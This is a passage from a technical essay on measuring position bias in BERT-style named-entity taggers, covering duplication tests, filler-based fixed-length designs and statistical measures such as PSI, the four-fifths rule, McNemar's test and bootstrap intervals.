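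A tagger that had learned the 60/20/20 split perfectly and always returned the most probable label would return O every time. This explains most of this result more simply than the exaggerated bias towards the largest class that Rehman and colleagues propose. The label can also stay O for meaningless strings while the probabilities change, so unchanged labels alone are weak evidence that the tagger has no bias.

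### Whether the results carry over to real text

The main objection to these tests is that nobody uses a tagger on random words. The strings are unlike anything in the model's training data, so its output on them may be weak evidence of how it handles a news report. The definition of content-independent bias also doesn't fit, because it concerns words with the same correct label, and the words in a random string have no correct labels. When a tagger has no other evidence, it is reasonable for it to guess from the label rates it learned for each position.

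Testing on random strings could overstate a real position effect, because most words in a random string have no clear label and position can influence the label more than in ordinary text. It could also understate the effect if the tagger labels every word O.

The best evidence on this question comes from *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026). Guo and Yuan tested five prompted models with 20 pairs of label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and looked for cases where a model almost always gave the same label, whatever the text. They then measured which label the model preferred without any solved examples. By chance, the preferred label would match the one the model had collapsed to about half the time. With the real text still in the prompt, they matched in 33 of 45 cases. With the text also removed, they matched in 28 of the 37 cases that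 could be measured, and in 18 of the 21 where the preference was fairly strong.

The size of the bias carried over to real texts less well. Guo and Yuan tried to repair 45 collapsed cases by subtracting the preference they had measured on empty inputs. This repaired 16 cases, as did subtracting the preference measured on random words from the task's own texts. Subtracting the average score over the real test texts brought all 45 back into balance, which is nearly guaranteed because it centres the scores, but it also restored accuracy in 36. In many of the failures, the preference measured on empty inputs was too small. In 18 of the severe cases it was less than 55% of the bias on real texts, and subtracting it repaired none of them.

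*Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) reached a similar conclusion using ten models and 279 tasks. Correcting with "N/A", the mask token and an empty string improved accuracy little or not at all, and made the bias considerably worse in models trained to follow instructions. Correcting with random words from the task worked better, but mostly didn't help the instruction-trained models when the prompt had eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz therefore measured bias on real texts with known labels. They averaged the model's probabilities separately for each correct label, so that common labels didn't dominate, and compared the result with an even split. An even split would be the wrong standard for a tagger, since most words really are O.

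All of these are prompted models, and their bias concerns which label they prefer overall, not how labels vary with position. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the solved examples in the prompt, which a tagger doesn't have, but it would be unwise to expect a smaller mismatch in taggers without evidence. A clear position effect on random words is a reason to test those positions first on real text. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

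A tester can also partly answer the objection by removing only some of the evidence. *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2022) tested a multiple-choice system built on RoBERTa by deleting the question and keeping the real answer choices. An unbiased system should favour none of them, but this one had significant preferences.

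For a tagger, the equivalent is to put a real surname such as "Bitar" among random words and vary its position. "Person" is a defensible correct label for the name in any position, so the tester can count errors and not just differences. The name still lacks the context of a real sentence, so tests on whole sentences, like those of Ben Amor and colleagues, have to follow.

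## Testing by moving real sentences within the input

A sentence from a labelled test set comes with the correct label for every word, so a tester can put it at different places in the input and count the errors at each. The tester also has to fill the space around the sentence, and this filler can itself change the labels the model predicts. Researchers have used copies of the same sentence, text from the same document, and unrelated text.

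### The duplication test

Ben Amor and colleagues use copies. When they repeat a test sentence x three times (k = 3), the input is

CLS x SEP x SEP x SEP

The tagger labels the whole input at once. The tester then splits the output back into the separate copies and calculates an F1 score for each position. F1(α) uses only the copy of each test sentence in position α, so F1(1) uses only the first copies. Every copy has the same correct labels as the original sentence, so the tester doesn't need to annotate anything new.

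If the sentence has n word pieces, copy α starts at position 1 + (α − 1)(n + 1), and an input of k copies is 1 + k(n + 1) tokens long. Ten copies of a 12-piece sentence make 131 tokens, with the last copy starting at position 118, so for short news sentences the test covers only about the first quarter of BERT's window. Ten copies of a 50-piece sentence make 511 tokens, and a longer sentence won't fit ten times.

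Ben Amor and colleagues ran the test for every k from 1 to 10 on CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes 5.0, UD English and TweeBank. They fine-tuned eight models for five epochs each, with five random seeds. The models were BERT; ELECTRA and ERNIE, which have absolute positions like BERT but different pretraining; two BERT variants with relative positions; RoFormer, a BERT variant with rotary positions; and the text-generating models GPT-2 and BLOOM.

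The experiments used only sentences between the first and third quartiles of length, the middle half of each dataset, for both training and testing. This makes the scores hard to compare with published results on the full test sets. It may also make the drops larger than those of an ordinary tagger, because the training data contained none of the long sentences that reach later positions.

Each cell below gives F1 on the sentence alone, then F1(5), then F1(10):

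| Model | Positions | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes 5.0 | TweeBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Absolute | 90.66 / 89.04 / 88.35 | 83.89 / 82.06 / 81.76 | 78.63 / 75.24 / 74.4 |
| ELECTRA | Absolute | 91.0 / 84.9 / 83.91 | 84.49 / 79.3 / 78.6 | 68.97 / 57.7 / 57.72 |
| BERT (key) | Relative | 90.47 / 85.77 / 85.53 | 84.53 / 79.37 / 79.0 | 81.8 / 77.39 / 76.9 |
| RoFormer | Rotary | 85.34 / 82.7 / 81.38 | 79.81 / 77.4 / 76.36 | 75.4 / 72.48 / 71.32 |
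| GPT-2 | Absolute | 79.16 / 57.3 / 43.3 | 63.6 / 60.46 / 53.21 | 79.28 / 61.3 / 48.7 |

On UD English the losses were small. BERT went from 95.73 to 95.04 at the fifth copy and 95.0 at the tenth.

BERT lost 1.6 points on CoNLL-2003 by the fifth copy and only 0.7 more by the tenth. If the loss grew evenly from copy to copy, less than half of it would have appeared by the fifth. The pattern looks more like a reaction to having any text in front of the sentence, or to an input longer than those in training, than like a steady decline with position.

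The position scheme doesn't explain the size of the loss very well either. On CoNLL-2003, ELECTRA lost three times as much as BERT, though both use the same scheme, and the relative-position BERT in the table lost about twice as much as ordinary BERT. Ben Amor and colleagues suggest that relative schemes may generalise less well to longer inputs in tagging.

GPT-2's score on CoNLL-2003 fell by 36 points, with a standard deviation of 11 points at the tenth copy. This is odd because repetition ought to help a left-to-right model. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so in the first copy GPT-2 has to label a name without access to the words that follow it. In later copies it can use a complete earlier copy. BLOOM, also a left-to-right model, was the only one to score higher in later copies than on the sentence alone, and this was on UD English, where it gained 1 point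 at the fifth copy and 0.3 at the tenth.

On OntoNotes, recall fell while precision stayed fairly steady for most position schemes other than BERT's absolute one, so those taggers were mostly missing entities in the later copies. In the "Bitar" error, by contrast, the tagger found the name but chose the wrong type. When a tagger is used to remove personal information, a missed name is usually the more harmful error, so it makes sense to report recall by position as well as F1.

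### What else changes from copy to copy

The tenth copy differs from the sentence alone in more than position. Its input is about ten times as long, has nine more separators, and consists of repeated text. Ben Amor and colleagues put SEP between copies because BERT's pretraining separated sentences this way. But a pretraining input held only two text segments, so a string with ten separators is still unlike the pretraining inputs.

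The copies also affect each other through attention. In the first layer, the vectors for "Bitar" in copies 1 and 10 differ only in the part that encodes position, so the tagger can use the first copy when labelling the tenth. This might hide a position bias by making the labels more alike, or it might spread an error from one copy to the rest. We can't tell which is happening from F1 scores alone. Real documents rarely contain the same sentence ten times in a row, so a tagger could do badly on this test and still work well in practice.

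A fairer comparison uses only the inputs with ten copies and sets copy 1 against copy 10. Both are in the same string, so the length, the number of separators and the amount of repetition are identical. Writing F1(α | k) for the score on copy α when there are k copies, the total loss splits into two parts:

F1 − F1(10 | 10) = [F1 − F1(1 | 10)] + [F1(1 | 10) − F1(10 | 10)]

The first bracket is the effect of making the input longer and repetitive while the scored sentence stays at the start. The second is the effect of moving that sentence to the end of an input of the same length. BERT's total loss on CoNLL-2003 is 2.31 points. If F1(1 | 10) were 90.5, moving the sentence would account for 2.15 of those points. If it were 88.5, moving the sentence would account for only 0.15, and length and repetition would account for the rest.

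Ben Amor and colleagues don't report F1(1 | 10). They average each F1(α) over several values of k, so F1(5) covers inputs with five to ten copies, while F1(10) covers only inputs with ten. Even the difference between these two scores therefore reflects length as well as position. They leave the relation between position bias and length to future work. Their code is public, so F1(1 | 10) should be easy to calculate, and it would make the results much more informative.

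Even at a fixed length, the copies still differ in context. Copy 1 comes right after CLS and has nine copies after it, while copy 10 has nine copies before it and only a separator after it. Comparing copies 2 and 9 is better because each has another copy on both sides. The amount of text on each side still differs, and a tester who controls only the text can't avoid this.

### Changing only the position numbers

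A tester with the model's code and weights can change a sentence's position without adding any text. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, call this a phase shift. They number the positions of a sentence's words from 101, for example, as if 100 tokens came before it. The models did better when CLS kept its usual place at the start and an end-of-sentence token came before the sentence, so the researchers used both settings throughout.

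They first tested whether models scored grammatical sentences higher than ungrammatical ones. Shifting the sentences' positions made every model much worse at this except RoBERTa, the one most like BERT. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, BART, GPT-2 and OPT on three sentence-classification tasks, with shifts of 0, 100, 200 or 300, and tested each model at all four shifts. Average scores fell whenever the shift in testing differed from the one in training.

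This is good evidence that fine-tuning can tie a model to the position numbers it trained on, since only those numbers changed. It is weaker evidence about how much a BERT tagger would lose, because the tasks need one label for the whole text and the averages include GPT-2 and OPT, text-generating models of the kind that had handled shifts worst in the grammar test.

A phase shift is a useful follow-up when the weights are public, though it isn't a black-box test. The shifted position numbers should stay consecutive. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) reports that skipping position numbers badly hurt the predictions of masked language models such as BERT, but not those of GPT-2. The method is of little use for relative or rotary encoders, because shifting every word equally doesn't affect them.

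### The start-position sweep

Luoma and Pyysalo fine-tuned BERT models for English, Dutch, Finnish, German and Spanish, then tested each sentence at different positions in the input. They first placed the sentence at position 1 of a window of 512 word pieces, then moved its start along in steps of 32. They filled the rest of the window with the sentences that came before and after it in the source. If a sentence would have run past the end of the window, they moved it back until it fitted, so the last few start positions are the same for long sentences. They did this on the development set with 48 combinations of training settings and five runs of each.

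The window size was constant, so input length alone can't explain a difference between start positions. Luoma and Pyysalo expected the middle position to be best. The English results fitted this, and in most cases scores rose as the sentence moved away from either end. But the curves fluctuated without a clear best position, so Luoma and Pyysalo combined the labels from several windows by majority vote instead of picking one position.

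The Dutch results differed most from what they expected. They later found that the sentences in the Dutch dataset are in random order, for copyright reasons. When they shuffled the sentences within documents in the other languages, performance did not drop significantly, so the random order probably does not explain the Dutch results.

The weaker scores near the edges may reflect missing context rather than a position bias that is independent of content. When the sentence is at position 1, the input omits everything that came before it in the document, possibly including the person's full name. When it is at the end of the window, the input omits everything that came after. Using real surrounding text makes the sweep realistic, but the context available to the tagger then changes with position. The sweep is still evidence against a steady decline in scores from the start of the window to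 the end.

### Why training on full windows may matter

Scores were lower in later copies in the duplication test, but they did not decline in the sweep. The difference most likely comes from the training data. Ben Amor and colleagues trained their taggers on single sentences of medium length, so the taggers had labelled examples only at early positions.

Luoma and Pyysalo trained on full windows, with one window starting at each sentence. A window holds dozens of sentences, so the same sentence appears in dozens of windows, at a different position in each. Names that come early in their sentences therefore appear throughout the input. This is similar to the balanced training that made Yu and colleagues' retrievers much less sensitive to position.

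Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, compare short and long training inputs more directly. They tested Laya, a model built on ModernBERT-large that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each question depended on a short passage, which they placed at chosen points in 1,800 tokens of office notices and similar filler. They tested these two fine-tuned versions of Laya with a window large enough to read everything:

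| Fine-tuning data | Passage first | After 100 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Short texts, median 34 tokens | 81.9% | 34.5% |
| The same, plus 761 long copies | 84.2% | 74.0% |

In the long copies, the passage appeared at a random position within 100 to 900 words of filler. Adding these copies to the training data removed most of the loss, although they made up only about a fifth of the examples. But the developers trained this version with a window of 1,024 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 53% when the passage began at token 1,000 or 1,500.

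The version with long copies also trained on 27% more examples, and Khan and T didn't run a control with the same number of extra short ones, so the extra data may explain part of the difference. Laya also gives one answer for the whole text, so filler can outweigh a short passage. A tagger labels each word separately, so filler should affect it less. The result makes it more likely that training on full windows protects a tagger, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much.

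The two tagging studies also differ in other ways. Luoma and Pyysalo used real context and, for English, the larger BERT. To settle the matter, someone would have to fine-tune the same BERT once on single sentences and once on full windows, then run both tests on each tagger. No published study seems to have done this.

### Recent results for taggers

No one seems to have published a repeat of the duplication test on ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3 either. The closest recent experiment, in *Named Entity Recognition using Sliding Window Approach* (2026), uses a BERT tagger for Marathi. Its test documents either repeat the same sentences four, eight or ten times or join different sentences at random. The tagger reads each document in overlapping windows of 20, 40, 60 or 80 tokens, one window at a time.

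The F1 score, averaged over entity types, stayed between 0.879 and 0.890 in all 24 combinations. Between 20-token and 80-token windows, it fell from 0.8902 to 0.8853 for sentences repeated eight times and from 0.8857 to 0.8789 for eight sentences joined at random. Recall dropped slightly as the windows grew, and the paper suggests that small windows are more like the short sentences in the training data.

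These small losses are weak evidence against position bias because position numbers restart in every window, so the tagger never had to label a word beyond position 80, even in the tenth copy. The paper also doesn't report a separate score for each copy. Its results are more useful as evidence that short windows can keep a tagger from having to label words at unfamiliar positions.

*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes a tagger that finds personal information in 35 languages. The tagger is a version of XLM-R-large, a multilingual encoder with absolute positions, fine-tuned on single sentences. Placing the preceding sentence before each input lowered its development score by 0.44 points (95% interval −0.90 to 0.00). An earlier version, trained on less data, gained 1.1 points on machine-labelled text when training included neighbouring sentences (interval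 0.01 to 2.18).

A preceding sentence can supply useful evidence, but it can also move the target to a less familiar position. The 0.44-point loss is the net result of both effects. The loss is small, and one extra sentence doesn't move the target very far. A tester who wants to measure the position effect separately has to use text that carries no evidence.

### A design with fixed length and neutral filler

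The best black-box design for most taggers is probably to place a real sentence in neutral filler, keep the total length constant, and change only how much filler comes first. The filler should contain no names or other entities and be unrelated to the real sentence. A tester can run the filler through the tagger by itself and replace any filler sentence in which the tagger finds an entity.

Testing with one kind of filler isn't enough, because the results depend on which kind is used. Khan and T found that the released version of Laya answered 79% of questions correctly without filler. With 800 tokens of filler, its accuracy averaged over passage positions was 57% for encyclopedic sentences, 52% for office notices and 42% for texts from its other tasks. The choice of filler also changed how well retraining seemed to work. The version trained with long copies, which had office notices as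 filler, beat the version trained on short texts by 27.6 points when tested with office notices. It was 13.2 points better with encyclopedic sentences and 2.0 points worse with texts from other tasks.

For a news tagger, a tester could use office notices, encyclopedic statements, and news sentences without entities as filler. Real documents contain many names, so it is also worth testing with filler that includes them. Those results belong in a separate column, because the names could be legitimate evidence for the target's label. A developer who plans to retrain the model should keep at least one kind of filler out of the new training data.

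Suppose the target sentence has 12 word pieces. The tester writes 24 blocks of filler and trims each to exactly 20 word pieces, checking the count with the model's tokenizer. With CLS at the start and SEP at the end, every input has 1 + 24 × 20 + 12 + 1 = 494 tokens, which fits into BERT's window. The position run looks like this:

| Blocks before | Target starts at | Blocks after | Total tokens |
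|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 23 | 494 |
| 6 | 121 | 18 | 494 |
| 12 | 241 | 12 | 494 |
| 18 | 361 | 6 | 494 |
| 23 | 461 | 1 | 494 |

The tester keeps one fixed block directly before the target and another directly after it, and moves all three together while leaving the other 22 blocks in the same order. Every row therefore contains exactly the same words, and the target never touches the edge of the input.

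In the length run, the target stays at position 21 and only the amount of text after it changes:

| Blocks before | Target starts at | Blocks after | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1 | 54 |
| 1 | 21 | 5 | 134 |
| 1 | 21 | 11 | 254 |
| 1 | 21 | 23 | 494 |

The last row is the same input as the first row of the position run, so the two runs need eight different inputs for each target and filler text. With 200 target sentences and five filler texts, that makes 8,000 inputs. The 200 sentences should also go through the tagger without filler, to show how much the filler itself changes the scores.

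Suppose recall for person names is 93% in the 54-token input and 92% in the 494-token input, with the target at position 21 in both, and that moving the target to position 461 in the longer input lowers recall to 85%. Adding text after the target then accounts for one percentage point of the drop, and moving the target later accounts for seven. If recall had instead fallen to 85% when the input was lengthened and stayed there when the target was moved, the tester would look for a problem with long inputs in general.

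Longer documents can lower accuracy even when the length run is flat. Khan and T lengthened their documents in two ways, with very different results for the version of Laya trained on short texts. When the passage was 100 tokens from the start, accuracy stayed between 34% and 36% as the document grew from 400 to 2,000 tokens. When the passage was at the very end, accuracy fell from 70% in a 400-token document to 50% in a 1,200-token one. Only text added before the passage did harm, and in the tagging design only the position run would pick up that effect.

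The position run can't separate the effect of a higher position number from that of more preceding text, because the two always change together in a black-box test. For a BERT tagger with public weights, a phase shift can help, since it changes only the position number. As with random strings, repeating the run at another length helps to distinguish the effects of distance from the start and distance from the end. With 12 blocks, for example, position 121 is in the middle of the input instead of the first quarter.

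The layout above has no separators between blocks. If users' inputs contain separators, the tester can cut each block to 19 word pieces and add SEP after it, which keeps the target at the same positions. Comparing results with and without separators then tests their effect, although the word piece lost from each block could also affect the results.

Some hosted taggers don't expose their tokenizer, so the tester has to count words and accept approximate positions. A service may also cut long texts into windows before passing them to the model, as the Marathi program does. A word's position in the submitted text then differs from its position in the model's input, so a flat result applies only to the service as a whole. For encoders with longer windows, the tester can add blocks until the inputs are as long as the documents users will send.

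## Measuring the size of the bias

The position run gives a score for each place in the input, and the tester then has to express the differences between them as a measure of bias. The choice of measure can decide whether a tagger seems biased at all. This table applies several measures to the CoNLL-2003 scores that Ben Amor and colleagues obtained in their duplication test:

| Model | F1 alone | F1(10) | Drop in points | PSI | Score ratio | Error ratio |
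|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.66 | 88.35 | 2.31 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.80 |
| ERNIE | 90.1 | 87.1 | 3.00 | 0.033 | 0.967 | 0.77 |
| RoFormer | 85.34 | 81.38 | 3.96 | 0.046 | 0.954 | 0.79 |
| BERT (key) | 90.47 | 85.53 | 4.94 | 0.055 | 0.945 | 0.66 |
| BERT (key-query) | 90.32 | 85.04 | 5.28 | 0.058 | 0.942 | 0.65 |
| ELECTRA | 91.0 | 83.91 | 7.09 | 0.078 | 0.922 | 0.56 |
| BLOOM | 75.15 | 68.8 | 6.35 | 0.084 | 0.916 | 0.80 |
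| GPT-2 | 79.16 | 43.3 | 35.86 | 0.453 | 0.547 | 0.37 |

The score ratio is F1(10) divided by the F1 for the sentence alone. The error ratio uses 100 − F1 as a rough error score for each of the two, and is the smaller error score divided by the larger. All of these figures include the effects of length and repetition as well as position.

### Drops in F1

The absolute drop in score is the simplest measure. The relative drop divides it by the starting score, which gives 2.5% for BERT and 45% for GPT-2. Researchers often confuse the two. For example, Ben Amor and colleagues describe BERT's loss as 3%, which is the relative drop rounded up, but GPT-2's as 36%, which is the absolute drop in points.

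Both versions make a loss look small when the starting score is high. BERT's F1 drops by only 2.5%, but its error score rises from 9.34 to 11.65, so a user would see about 25% more errors in the tenth copy.

A single F1 score can also hide a large loss in one class. Suppose 600 of 2,000 entities are persons, and recall for persons falls from 92% to 84% while recall for everything else stays the same. Overall recall then falls by only 2.4 points. Recall is therefore worth reporting for each class at each position. Precision should be reported with it, because a tagger that labelled every late word as a person would have perfect recall for late persons.

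### Flipped labels

The flip rate is the share of items whose label changes when the tester moves them:

flip rate = (number of items with different labels at the two positions) / (number of items)

Suppose a tester places each of 2,000 entities once early and once late in the input. The tagger labels 70 of them correctly only when they appear early, and 30 only when they appear late. Another 20 change from one wrong label to another. The flip rate is 120/2,000, or 6%, while recall falls by (70 − 30)/2,000, or 2 percentage points, from the early position to the late one.

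The flip rate doesn't require correct labels, so a tester can measure it on any text. But it measures how unstable the model's predictions are, and instability is not necessarily bias. If 50 entities had changed from correct to incorrect and 50 from incorrect to correct, the flip rate would still be at least 5%, but recall would not have changed.

The measured bias also depends on which words the tester counts. Ben Amor and colleagues note that words labelled O outnumber the others about five to one in CoNLL-2003. If 5% of entity words flip and no O words do, the flip rate over all words is only about 0.8%.

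### The position sensitivity index

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, introduced the position sensitivity index for document retrieval:

PSI = 1 − min(s) / max(s)

Here s is the set of scores across positions. The table's values use only two scores per model, so they would be higher if another copy scored lower than the tenth. When the best score comes from the sentence alone and the worst from the last copy, PSI equals the relative drop.

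PSI depends only on the scores at the best and worst positions. A tagger that scores 90, 90, 90 and 72 at four positions has a PSI of 0.2, and so does one that scores 90, 72, 72 and 72, although the second does badly at three positions instead of one. PSI also doesn't show whether a model does worse early or late in a document. In *PosIR* (2026), a retrieval benchmark, most models did worse on information near the end of a document, but NV-Embed-v2 did better there. A tester should publish the score at every position and use PSI only as a summary.

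Another weakness is that multiplying all the scores by the same factor leaves PSI unchanged, so a consistently poor model can look good. After balanced training, Yu and colleagues' GPT-2-medium retriever had a PSI of 0.080 and an average score of 0.283. Their BERT-base retriever had a worse PSI of 0.136 but a much better average score of 0.487. Yu and colleagues therefore read PSI alongside the average score.

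*PosIR* also reports that PSI tends to rise with document length. If taggers behave similarly, a PSI from ten short copies of a sentence can't be compared with one from a 494-token input.

Random variation also raises PSI, because chance tends to widen the gap between the best and worst scores. Suppose a tagger's true recall is 90% at all ten positions, and the tester measures each position with a separate set of 1,000 entities. The gap would average about three points, giving a PSI of about 0.03, which is higher than BERT's in the table. Using the same sentences at every position reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Shuffling the positions within each sentence gives a baseline, as it does for the total variation distance.

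### The four-fifths rule

Some testers call a model biased only if its score for one group falls below 80% of its score for another. This threshold comes from US guidelines on hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group, and generally treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the ratio is 60%, which is below the threshold.

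On CoNLL-2003, GPT-2 fails with a score of 0.547, and the other seven models pass, including BERT with 0.975. Five of the eight would fail if the threshold were 0.95, and all of them would fail if it were 0.98.

Changing what the ratio measures has a similar effect. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) points out that the ratio of favourable outcomes generally differs from the ratio of unfavourable ones. In the table, one model fails on scores, but seven fail on errors. BERT narrowly passes, at 0.802, and BLOOM narrowly fails, at 0.796. The two ratios can differ greatly for a good tagger. If recall is 99% for one group and 96% for another, the score ratio is 0.97, but the tagger misses the second group's names four times as often.

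The original rule also allows exceptions to its cut-off. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Watkins and colleagues add that US courts give more weight to significance tests, and that passing or failing the rule doesn't settle a discrimination case.

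The EEOC now plans to withdraw the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) projects a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027, though the law on discriminatory effects would remain. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. In any case, the guidelines concern people competing for jobs, and they don't support 80% as a sensible standard for a tagger's recall.

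In *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, Calix and Ben-Joseph chose a strict threshold partly because other researchers had treated differences within a model's margin of error as bias. Calix and Ben-Joseph at first found no bias in their own tagger. Their concern about noise is reasonable, but a confidence interval handles it better, because a strict threshold also dismisses small differences that are real.

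### Setting the threshold from the cost of errors

A better threshold starts from the harm that the extra errors would do:

extra missed names = (names in late positions) × (early recall − late recall)

Suppose a hospital uses a tagger to remove 50,000 names a year that appear in late positions, and decides it can accept at most 250 extra missed names because of position. The largest acceptable drop in recall is then 250/50,000, or 0.5 percentage points. Under the four-fifths rule, recall could fall from 95% to 76%, which would mean 9,500 extra missed names. A drop of two or three points might be harmless for a news archive that uses the same tagger to suggest search terms.

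The organisation that uses the tagger should probably set this threshold, since it knows how many documents it has and what happens after an error. When the errors mainly harm other people, such as patients, those people or their representatives should have a say. A developer has an interest in a lenient threshold. A tester can do the arithmetic but has no special authority to decide how many missed names are acceptable. Whoever decides should choose both the threshold and the measure before seeing the results, because switching from scores to errors can reverse the verdict.

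### Testing whether a difference is real

Even a drop larger than the threshold could be an accident of the test sentences. Because the same entities appear at both positions, the tester can use McNemar's test, which looks only at entities that the tagger gets right in one position and wrong in the other. If position made no systematic difference, a change would be equally likely in either direction. Let b be the number right early and wrong late, and c the number wrong early and right late. Then

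z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In the invented example, b is 70 and c is 30, so z = 40/√100 = 4. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about six times in 100,000. With 500 entities and the same rates, the expected counts are 17.5 and 7.5, so z = 10/√25 = 2, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance nearly 5% of the time. When b + c is below about 25, an exact binomial test is safer than this approximation.

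Recall falls by two points in both cases. The 95% interval is about 1.0 to 3.0 points with 2,000 entities and 0.05 to 3.95 with 500. The interval is more useful than z because the tester can compare it with the threshold. With a half-point threshold, 2,000 entities are enough to conclude that the drop is too large, but 500 are not.

A small bias can produce a large z on a large test set. With 200,000 entities, 5,200 changes for the worse and 4,800 for the better give a z of 4, but recall has fallen by only 0.2 percentage points.

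McNemar's test works for recall because the tagger labels each true entity either correctly or incorrectly. F1 also depends on false positives, so it needs another method, such as resampling.

### Resampling whole sentences

McNemar's test treats entities as independent, but they often aren't. If moving a sentence that lists three footballers makes the tagger miss one of them, it may well miss the other two. Those three errors then carry less information than errors in three unrelated sentences. Treating every token as independent is worse, because a single mistake about a long name can change several labels.

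The bootstrap can deal with this by resampling whole sentences. From a test set of 1,000 sentences, the tester draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn sentence keeps all its entities and its results at both positions. The tester calculates the drop in F1 for this sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of the drops is an approximate 95% confidence interval. If several test sentences come from the same article, resampling whole articles is better.

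The size of the correction depends on how many entities share a sentence and how similarly they behave. With m entities per sentence and a correlation of ρ between their changes, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With three entities per sentence and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6. The z of 4 becomes 3.2, and the z of 2 becomes 1.6, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

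The same reasoning applies to filler. The design with 200 target sentences and five filler texts makes 8,000 inputs but has only 200 independent sentences. Resampling the 8,000 inputs separately would make the results look far more certain than they are.

### Testing many positions

A tester who compares nine later positions with the first runs nine tests. If the tagger has no bias and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Testing four entity types at each position makes 36 tests and raises the chance to 84%.

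With the Bonferroni correction, a result needs a z of about 2.8 to be significant when there are nine tests, and about 3.2 when there are 36. This is stricter than necessary, because results at different positions come from the same sentences and so are usually similar. A simpler solution is to choose one main comparison in advance, such as position 21 against position 461 for person names, and treat the rest as suggestions for later tests. Testing only the best and worst positions, picked after seeing the scores, is a mistake because it ignores all the comparisons that went into the choice.

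### How many entities to test

A test that is too small can easily miss a real bias. The chance of detecting a bias of a given size is the test's statistical power. For a single comparison at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of entities needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × p / d²

where p is the share of entities that change between right and wrong, and d is the drop in recall that the tester wants to detect. In the invented example p is 0.05 and d is 0.02, so n is about 980. To detect a one-point drop with the same p, the tester would need four times as many. The 500-entity version has only about a 50% chance of detecting the two-point drop.

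These figures assume independent entities. Applying the factor of 1.6 for shared sentences raises 980 to about 1,570, and a Bonferroni correction for nine positions raises it further, to about 2,600. The calculation applies to each class separately, so a rare class may need a much larger test set than the dataset can supply.

If the 200 target sentences in the fixed-length design hold two names each, the test has 400 names. At the same rate of changes, it could reliably detect a drop of three or four points but could easily miss a two-point drop. A result that isn't significant is therefore weak evidence that a tagger has no bias. The whole interval should lie below the threshold before anyone concludes that any bias is acceptably small.

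### One tagger or a training recipe

Testing more sentences gives a more precise estimate of one tagger's bias, but can't establish whether another tagger trained the same way would have the same bias. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish findings about a single trained model from findings about the procedure that produced it. To make the procedure easier to study, they pretrained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, and released all the models.

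Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT five times and finds drops of 0.5, 3.5, 1, 4 and 1 points, each measured on a very large test set. The average is 2 points, but with only five runs the 95% confidence interval for the recipe's average drop is about 0 to 4, so the recipe may or may not produce biased taggers on average. Narrowing that interval would take more training runs, because adding test sentences would not help. Anyone using the fourth tagger still faces a 4-point drop, whatever happened in the other runs. For a released model such as bert-base-NER, the tester can therefore treat the model as fixed and consider only variation between test sentences.

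Ben Amor and colleagues' five runs suggest that random variation in fine-tuning doesn't explain BERT's 2.31 drop in score. The standard deviation was 0.18 for sentences alone and 0.31 for the tenth copy. Even if the two sets of scores varied independently, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.16, and the drop is 14 times that. The standard deviations don't include uncertainty from the choice of test sentences.

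The Multi-Bootstrap, developed by Sellam and colleagues, accounts for both sources of variation. It draws a random sample of training runs and, separately, a random sample of test examples, calculates the average score, and repeats this many times. They prove that it works for scores averaged over examples, such as accuracy, and conjecture that it works for many others. For a tagger, the examples should again be whole sentences, and the early and late results of each drawn run should stay together.

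Fine-tuning the same BERT five times doesn't capture variation from pretraining. A researcher could fine-tune a tagger from each of the 25 released models and run the position test on all of them, without any new pretraining. This would show whether the bias is typical of BERT taggers trained on CoNLL-2003 or partly specific to the one BERT that most developers use.

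## What a black-box test shows and what it cannot show

A good position test can establish that a tagger misses more names at position 461 than at position 21. Testers usually want to conclude more than that, and outputs alone support some of these further conclusions much better than others. Testers may want to attribute the difference to position rather than to the particular names they moved, or to explain what goes wrong inside the model. They may also want to predict how many errors users will see or, if they found no difference, to declare the tagger unbiased.

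### Crossing names and places

Suppose a tester moves a sentence about Bitar to a late position and the tagger stops labelling the name as a person. The tagger may do worse on all names in late positions, or this name may be so borderline that almost any edit would change its label. The tester can't separate these explanations with one name, but can with a crossed design, in which every name appears in every position.

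The rotation of random words treated a word's score as the sum of one part for the word and one for the place. A crossed design adds a third part:

s(w, i) = a(w) + b(i) + c(w, i)

Here s(w, i) is the score for "person" when name w stands at place i. The term a(w) depends only on the name and b(i) only on the place. The last term, c(w, i), is the interaction, meaning any extra effect of putting this particular name in this particular place. For two names w and v, the tester calculates

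[s(w, early) − s(w, late)] − [s(v, early) − s(v, late)]

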